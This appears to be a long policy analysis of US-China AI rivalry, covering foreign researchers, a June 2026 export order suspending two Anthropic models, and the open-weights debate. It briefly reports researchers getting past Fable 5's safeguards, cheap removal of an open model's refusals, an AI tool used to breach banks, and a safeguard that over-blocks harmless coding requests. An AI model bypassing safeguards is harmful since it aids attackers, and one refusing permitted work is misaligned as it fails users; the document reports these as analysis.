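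Despite their alarm, Harris and Harris also want a way to vet, clear and hire foreign researchers. They call Chinese researchers invaluable to American technology, and propose expanding a programme that already lets US national laboratories give foreign staff limited access. They differ from Just Security on how intrusive the checks should be, and would have some researchers hand over personal phones and laptops.

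### The dependence argument

The argument that restrictions would damage the American lead also has three premises:

1. Researchers from China contribute much of that lead.
2. A release restriction justified by rivalry with China would cause many of them to leave, or to stay away.
3. The loss would be greater than the benefit of keeping the model from China.

The first premise is well supported. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research. He said that nobody can know how many people engage in economic espionage, but he found it very hard to imagine that the thefts could match this contribution. This is a powerful objection to keeping Chinese researchers out, but not to withholding models, because a laboratory can employ a researcher from Beijing and still decline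 to publish its weights.

The argument therefore depends on the second premise. The most commonly cited case is that of Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned on 19 September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to leave to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the phrase. The other 60 per cent involved internal information that Yao could not reveal.

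Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, an American-owned competitor, and did not go to China. Another researcher called Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent at around the same time, so the two are easily confused. The Yao who left Anthropic, a physicist, had not worked at OpenAI, and wrote that Anthropic had been "my first, and the only, AI job".

The case has some connection with a release restriction, because Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its models that same month and Yao may have been referring to the announcement. But Yao's stated complaint was about what Anthropic had called China. Yao did not object in the post to withholding models from anyone, and Anthropic could have kept the rule while describing China differently.

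Different policies would affect a Chinese researcher in an American laboratory in very different ways:

| Policy | Direct effect on the researcher | Evidence that it drives people away |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model's weights private | None, since staff can still work with the model | No documented case |
| Refusing Chinese-owned companies as customers | None | Yao's case at most, through the wording |
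| Calling China an enemy | May feel unwelcome | Yao's case, for part of the decision |
| Tighter visa rules | May be unable to come or stay | Students' stated worries, and long delays |
| Barring foreign nationals from internal models | May be unable to do the job | Too brief a trial to tell |

The last row refers to a government order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models for about two weeks.

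The students Nikkei Asia interviewed at NeurIPS in 2025 talked mostly about visas and distrust of the government. A doctoral student in Texas worried about what President Trump might do to visa holders. Another, in Florida, felt the atmosphere had become tense but was still wondering whether to seek permanent residency and work for an American defence company.

One student, at Princeton, did mention access to technology. The student was considering a job at ByteDance and had heard a rumour that staff in the Beijing laboratories of companies like Microsoft could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. If so, the student said, it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company. This is hearsay about tools for employees in China, but it suggests that researchers want to work with the best systems, and that a restriction would be more likely to drive them away if it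 limited their own access than if it limited only the public's.

Departures do not suggest a large effect so far. Of 100 China-educated researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later (see the previous section). Those years included the first controls on advanced chips, long visa delays and the growth of American frontier models that nobody could download. The figure rules out a mass departure among established researchers, but without a comparison group it can't show that these conditions had no effect. Some of the 13 who left might have stayed in a friendlier climate.

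Researchers who never come to America are harder to count. The share of China-educated researchers who work or study there has fallen steeply, but Sheehan gives a reason unrelated to American policy. Five or ten years ago, he said, researchers had to go to the United States to do the best AI research, whereas now China has plenty of opportunities at the forefront. Several Chinese companies had recruiting booths at NeurIPS.

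The possible loss is still large enough to take seriously. If 35 per cent of top researchers at American institutions are China-educated and a policy made one in ten of them leave, the United States would lose 3.5 per cent of its top researchers, and China might gain many of them. A rule that denied Chinese staff access to their own laboratory's models could plausibly cause such departures, but nobody has shown that withholding model weights from the public does.

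Secrecy may even encourage researchers to move between American laboratories. Yao did not want to learn AI from only one laboratory, especially because people doing core research no longer write papers. When laboratories stop publishing, working at another laboratory is one of the few ways to learn what its researchers know. These moves spread know-how between American companies, and sometimes to Chinese ones, without any theft.

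### The framing argument

Khosla described AI as a "tech economic war with China" and called winning it a matter of patriotism. The framing argument is that this language divides a community whose members study together, use one another's results and move between the same employers. Its premises are that AI research is shared across borders and that a policy based on national rivalry must therefore rest on a mistake.

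NeurIPS 2025 supports the first premise. ByteDance was a leading sponsor of the conference in San Diego, and its recruiters spoke English and Chinese. A graduate student from Toronto who uses AI in biology visited the company's booth because few other companies worked on speeding up scientific discovery. A researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers. Moonshot AI's founder trained in Pittsburgh, and American companies run laboratories in Beijing. It is therefore hard to say which country an idea belongs to, and absurd to treat a Chinese-born engineer in California as part of the other side.

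But researchers mostly share published work. The leading American laboratories withhold their best models and many of their methods from one another as well as from China, so frontier development is much less collaborative than the conference suggests.

The second premise is the weaker one. Researchers can be friends while their governments prepare for war, and an army that gets a model for finding software flaws can use it whatever the model's developers think of nationalism. The case for restriction on rivalry grounds rests on what the People's Liberation Army and China's security services would do with a model, and a description of who attends NeurIPS does not address that concern.

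The argument is a good objection to policies that treat nationality as a measure of risk, and to counting every gain for a Chinese company or patient as an American loss. It also gives laboratories a reason to leave China out of their explanations when they can. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers and withholds it from the public in every country doesn't need to mention China, and Yao's account suggests that doing so can lead staff to leave.

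## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It is also the clearest example so far of what happens when a government restricts a model by nationality.

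### From voluntary review to shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down |
| 26 June | The department allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
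| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The executive order called on developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

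Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

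A second letter, on 26 June, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. After two weeks, officials were largely deciding access by employer rather than nationality.

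The controls ended after Anthropic trained a stricter safeguard, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

### How export law reached people in the United States

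Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The order applied them to Anthropic's models in four steps:

1. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes.
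2. The letter covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
3. The department treated using a model as a release of technology, even though the user receives only answers.
4. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model.

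The definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. The order therefore barred a British engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office, but not a Chinese-born colleague with a green card. It could affect many of the company's researchers (an earlier section covers what is known about their origins), but it did not single out people with ties to China.

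The third step is the most legally doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Companies have widely relied on these opinions. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

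Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates the government's best reply, which is that access amounts to release because users can distil the model. The essay doubts that this would succeed, because giving a foreign national in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

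In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) says export law applies much more naturally to a model's weights. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a rule limited to them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Rozenshtein adds that such a rule would make foreign talent harder to recruit, which is the dependence argument from the previous section.

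Americans lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models. Asking account holders for passports would not have been enough, because many businesses build a model into their own software, which employees of many nationalities use. A mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so shutting the models down was the only safe way to comply at short notice.

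### How far China figured in the decision

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The two reports are compatible because one of those laws allows controls where there is such a risk. Lutnick therefore had to assert the risk, and he did so without describing any actual diversion.

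Officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, according to one unnamed person cited in Semafor (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Albergotti could not establish which group or how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their discussions.

The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that officials had also objected to a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list of Mythos users because they suspected it of ties to China. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Concern about who was using Mythos therefore predated the discovery of the weakness in Fable 5.

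Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

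How the order began and ended suggests that safety mattered more than rivalry. Officials first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, which would have cut off Americans too. They lifted the controls because Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised closer cooperation, not because Chinese developers had caught up. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order probably applied to foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If so, the nationality restriction was mainly a way to get a model off the market quickly, and fear of China was the legal justification.

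Those grounds fit the order badly. The military-intelligence rule applies to a specific group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered users from every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that rule.

### The dispute over Anthropic's conduct

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, according to Sacks, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

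A senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), claiming that the company was slow to engage and had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat, that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything. The main accounts of the calls come from participants or people speaking for one side, so it is hard to tell who is right.

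Anthropic objected on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

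Sacks denied that the Pentagon's earlier, separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had influenced the order. Some critics suspected that it had, but the restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that the government was not concerned only with Anthropic.

### The earlier rule on model weights

The government had tried to control AI models once before. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold used as a proxy for capability.

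| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any closed model above the computing threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What needed a licence | Exporting the weights | Any use by a foreign person |
| Open weights | Exempt | Not addressed |
| Form | Published rule, open to public comment | Private letter to one company |
| End | Dropped in May 2025 | Lifted after 18 days |

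Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a much broader restriction on two models. Having dropped the 2025 rule, it had no published category of controlled AI models to apply, which helps explain why it relied on a private letter.

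The exemption for open weights is a problem for anyone who wants to use export controls to keep models from China. A rival gains most from a model it can download, yet the 2025 rule applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain weights once they are public. Export law also generally excludes published information. A company could therefore have avoided the 2025 rule by publishing its model's weights, which would have made them available to China.

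### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials the model beforehand, and they had asked for a limited launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

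Although no export order forced OpenAI to wait, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the case as evidence of a new policy for the whole industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June executive order had effectively set up compulsory approval under the name of voluntary testing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), pointing out that the administration was deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

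The executive order formally disclaims a licensing system, and Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create one without statutory authority. But the order against Anthropic cited a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, and showed what might happen to a company that refused a request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an official also said any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

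A company that can lose its main product within hours has little choice about cooperating. The voluntary process therefore works much like a licence for the most capable American models, but without published criteria or a clear right of appeal. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are judging a model by its safeguards or by what China might gain from it while the framework stays secret. The process does not cover Chinese developers. Isaac Harris, who heads the Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

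### What the order cost, and whether it delayed China

| Who lost access | Model | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The public and businesses, in the United States and abroad | Fable 5 | About 18 days |
| US organisations approved on 26 June | Mythos 5 | About two weeks |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | At least 18 days |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both | About two weeks for Mythos 5, and 18 days for Fable 5 |

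Anthropic said Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use the company's other models, so for many the only loss was Fable 5's advantage over the next best one. The loss was more serious for defenders, who had only about four months with Mythos 5 before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on several hacking tests. Approved American organisations lost access for about two weeks of that period, and foreign partners lost more time. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

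No public evidence shows that the order delayed a Chinese developer or intelligence service. Anthropic already barred users in China, who could reach the models only through relays or other workarounds. A relay operator could probably have found an American to open an account, so a nationality check alone would not have stopped this access. Shutting down both models completely did stop it, but Chinese developers could still distill Anthropic's older models during the shutdown.

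Any delay would also have been very short. Suppose that every Chinese laboratory had been using Fable 5 secretly, and that it made their researchers 20 per cent more productive than the best alternative did. By the formula in the earlier section on delays, 18 days without it would have cost them

(1.2 − 1) × 18 = 3.6 days

of progress.

China already had a model with the abilities that caused the alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do everything Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. Administration officials maintained that the weakness gave access to far more dangerous abilities. If they were right, blocking a hostile intelligence service for 18 days could have prevented some attacks, but no public evidence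 shows that it did.

If a Chinese group was using Mythos, the government could have asked Anthropic to close the accounts involved. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, several weeks before the order, Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. That request concerned a suspected link to China, and no one else lost access to the model.

The order may have had a longer-lasting effect on American allies, whose companies and public services lost Fable 5 without warning. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said UK hospitals had been using it. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Other European politicians renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing facilities that their own countries control.

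Stefanie Kam, who studies China at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, warned in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) that sweeping controls could push innovation offshore while China advances. An 18-day interruption may be too short to make many customers switch. But a foreign hospital or bank choosing a model now has to consider that Washington might cut off an American one overnight, whereas nobody can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model it has already downloaded.

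## The same rivalry as an argument for release

Some people who take the rivalry with China as seriously as Vinod Khosla does conclude that the United States should release more models. They argue that the world will build on Chinese models if American ones are closed. If a foreign hospital chooses a Chinese model because nobody can switch it off, for example, the United States has lost a customer through its caution. They also argue that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and that American restraint is useless because China will not follow.

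Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes the arguments about adoption and defence. Its 25 signatories include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The letter never names China, but it appeared eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Several signatories stand to gain from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run them.

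### Whose models the world builds on

The signatories write that American leadership in AI will be judged by whether open AI spreads through the whole economy, "not by one frontier AI model." They argue that open weights let a small company or a university avoid paying a frontier laboratory for every task and getting locked into one supplier.

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, extends the argument to other countries. Jamison argues that American operating systems and cloud services became global standards because people everywhere wanted them. Countries that build on American AI will likewise be more inclined to adopt American technical standards and buy American products, but if Washington turns foreign customers away, they will go to its competitors. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the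 Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

Chinese open models are popular. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating their use in the United States. Their November 2026 report includes download figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, counts derivatives, which are new models adapted from existing ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* cites usage data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models.

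| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the leading site for open models, over a year | 41% were of Chinese models | Whether anyone used the model afterwards |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, October 2026 | The three most popular models were Chinese | Use through a developer's own website or API |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, March 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen had over 100,000, the most of any family | Closed models, which outsiders cannot adapt and republish |

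All three measures leave out most use of closed American models, so they show that China leads in open models but not that it leads in AI use as a whole.

The House committees also studied three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer noticed it. DoorDash has authorised 25 families of Chinese models for uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. Airbnb says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

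*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that American restrictions may themselves have encouraged China's turn to openness. The paper examines the weeks around the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and three rounds of American export controls on advanced chips. It counts forks, the copies of a project that programmers make on the software-sharing site GitHub in order to work on it. Around these policy decisions, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the researchers associated with China, and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

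The evidence is weaker than that difference suggests. Jin and colleagues inferred a developer's country from the time of day and treated 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese, so they probably counted many people in Europe and India as Chinese. The last decision, on 2 December 2024, also came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released its V3 model, which would have drawn attention to such projects anyway. And the restrictions applied mainly to chips, so the results can't show what happens when American companies withhold models.

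### Whether adoption brings power or only market share

The House committees compare Chinese models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees think models will be even harder to remove, because people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

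The comparison exaggerates China's hold over its users. A company can run downloaded weights on American servers without any contact with the developer, and the developer can't switch the model off. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a contract with one. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A six-month delay would matter more for a power grid than for a delivery company.

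China could still gain power from adoption, for example by changing the terms for later models. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the committees cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A company that expects a better free model every few months might have to start paying, but it could also keep using the old version for free or switch to another supplier.

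Adoption may also help China build better models. The USCC describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Jamison makes a similar claim about the data that users generate. That data is most useful to developers who host their own models, because a developer learns nothing from conversations when a company such as Airbnb runs the model on its own servers. The developer can still learn from published derivatives, and Jin and colleagues found that the best of these repeatedly matched or beat the official models they came from. But American developers can study the same derivatives.

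More worryingly, widely used models might contain flaws that favour China. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This finding does not show that anyone intended the flaw, which could be a side effect of training models to avoid such topics. But a deliberate weakness in a model that thousands of companies had built into their software would give Chinese intelligence services leverage.

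Open models can also help a country gain power through its hardware. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes a Chinese effort to connect open models to Huawei's chips and other Chinese hardware. If programmers around the world got used to writing for those chips, the chips would be easier to sell and American chip controls would be less effective.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) offers five explanations for Chinese openness, which include two other benefits. China gains prestige, and its free models reduce the revenue that American frontier laboratories use to buy computing power. But a free American model would also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

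So far, China has gained users and prestige, but there is little evidence that it has gained power over the companies that use its models. Commercial dependence might still deepen. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that companies are using Chinese models without disclosing it. Patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, so the patent data would miss much of the recent growth.

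Even if adoption does bring power, it doesn't follow that the United States should publish its best models. Most users want something cheap and good enough. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* puts Chinese models at about 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. American companies could compete for these users with open models about as good as China's, which would give the Chinese army little it couldn't already download. Hsu roughly agrees, opposing broad restrictions on American models but calling targeted controls on frontier capabilities necessary.

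Removing restrictions would not by itself produce competitive American open models, because American law is not the reason they are scarce. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines all publish open weights, but the highest-ranked American open model came tenth in the independent ranking that the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The leading American laboratories make more money by selling access, which is why the chairmen of the two committees asked President Trump to give developers of American open models access to federal computing power and to have government agencies use their products.

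Jamison's argument doesn't require open weights, since a foreign bank can build on an American model it reaches over the internet. The argument is strongest against measures like the June 2026 order, which cut off foreign customers without warning. Jamison accepts that denying advanced capabilities to hostile governments sometimes makes sense, as long as ordinary foreign customers keep their access.

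### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

The July letter's signatories also argue that openness makes countries safer. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse their responses. Open weights give many teams such models at once and let outside researchers look for faults in the models themselves. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a breach or failure in one could do widespread damage before outsiders noticed.

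Rivalry with China strengthens this argument. Chinese hackers can use Chinese models whatever American companies do, so withholding American models might weaken only their targets. American defenders can download Chinese models too, but a power company has good reason not to let one examine its network. Running an American open model on its own machines would avoid this problem, and the company wouldn't have to send details of its weaknesses to an AI laboratory.

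Amodei answered the letter in the July statement that Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access and increase competition, but disputed the claim that they help defenders more than attackers and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Protecting people would take years even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

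The disagreement is largely about timing. Suppose that attackers need *a* months after a release to use a new capability and that defenders need *d* months to protect people from it. The public is then exposed for

E = max(0, d − a)

months. If a weapon took six months and protection took 24, people would be exposed for 18 months. Giving defenders the same model would help only as far as it shortened *d*. It might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to each patient.

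Software is easier to defend, because a single fix can protect every computer that installs it, so the letter's argument is strongest here. Even so, defenders are often delayed. By November 2026, volunteers had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to free software projects. The House committees describe an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days that autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. The tool was made for penetration testing, in which organisations attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The banks could have used it first, so access to the same tool was not enough to protect them.

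A developer can't easily solve this by publishing a model that helps only defenders, because others can remove its safeguards. According to the committees, removing them from Zhipu's newest open model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. A developer that hosts its model can give a bank's security team more freedom than it gives an anonymous customer.

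Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may well be true of the systems themselves, since a closed model can also have hidden faults. But even if nobody can tamper with a hospital's copy of a model, someone could still use another copy to help attack the hospital.

Amodei wants models tested before release to determine which are dangerous. The signatories also support testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are close if a test can demonstrate a harm, but if only an actual attack can, the evidence will come too late to recall the weights.

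The risk of biological weapons is a good reply to the letter, but it is a poor reason to withhold models from China in particular. A pandemic would spread to both the United States and China, so China also has a reason to restrict models that increase this risk. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on AI and biological weapons may be possible for this reason.

### Whether American restraint puts the United States at a disadvantage

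In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected to any new agency for regulating the technology. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He wrote that making models wait for testing and approval would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026) reports the objection in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Kahn replies that some Chinese AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. He adds that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

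Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives a fuller reply. The case for giving up regulation to win a race rests on three assumptions:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows development enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri rejects the first assumption because AI capabilities spread quickly. The best evidence is that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 but about $450,000 in 2022. Abiri also cites weaker evidence, the shrinking gap between American and Chinese scores on a popularity leaderboard. If leads disappear within months, the United States loses little by pausing for a safety test. But this also weakens the rivalry argument for restricting release, because hiding a model from China would bring little benefit.

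Abiri's evidence against the second assumption is mixed. China has required security assessments for AI services since August 2023, and Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot reportedly waited about six months for approval. Most later models passed within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. So regulation can become fast, but it can cause a substantial delay at first. Abiri also points to a British programme in which financial companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger companies were probably more likely to complete it.

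Chinese regulation doesn't fully refute Sacks's argument either. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China and include reviews of the models' output. They didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights worldwide. Sacks is wrong if he means that Chinese developers face no constraints, but China had not adopted an equivalent limit on releasing powerful models.

Abiri's objection to the third assumption does not depend on what China does. If the United States releases a dangerous model without safeguards to stay ahead, its adversaries soon have the same capability, and Americans face the added risk in the meantime.

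In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws that would make the largest AI developers publish safety policies and test whether their models could help with attacks that kill large numbers of people. Testing might cost a company $25 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more that training GPT-6 might cost. People at AI laboratories suggested that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1 per cent of training. Alexander added another 1 per cent for independent audits and chips that report their location.

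If rules add a fraction c to the cost of training, a country with R times its rival's computing power can train a model only

R / (1 + c)

times as large as its rival's. With R at 10 and c at 0.02, the American advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead depends on the logarithm of computing power, the time lost is

T × log₁₀(1 + c),

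where T is the length of that lead. Rules that added 2 per cent would cost the United States three to six days. Even if Alexander had underestimated the cost and it came to 10 per cent, the loss would be only 15 to 30 days.

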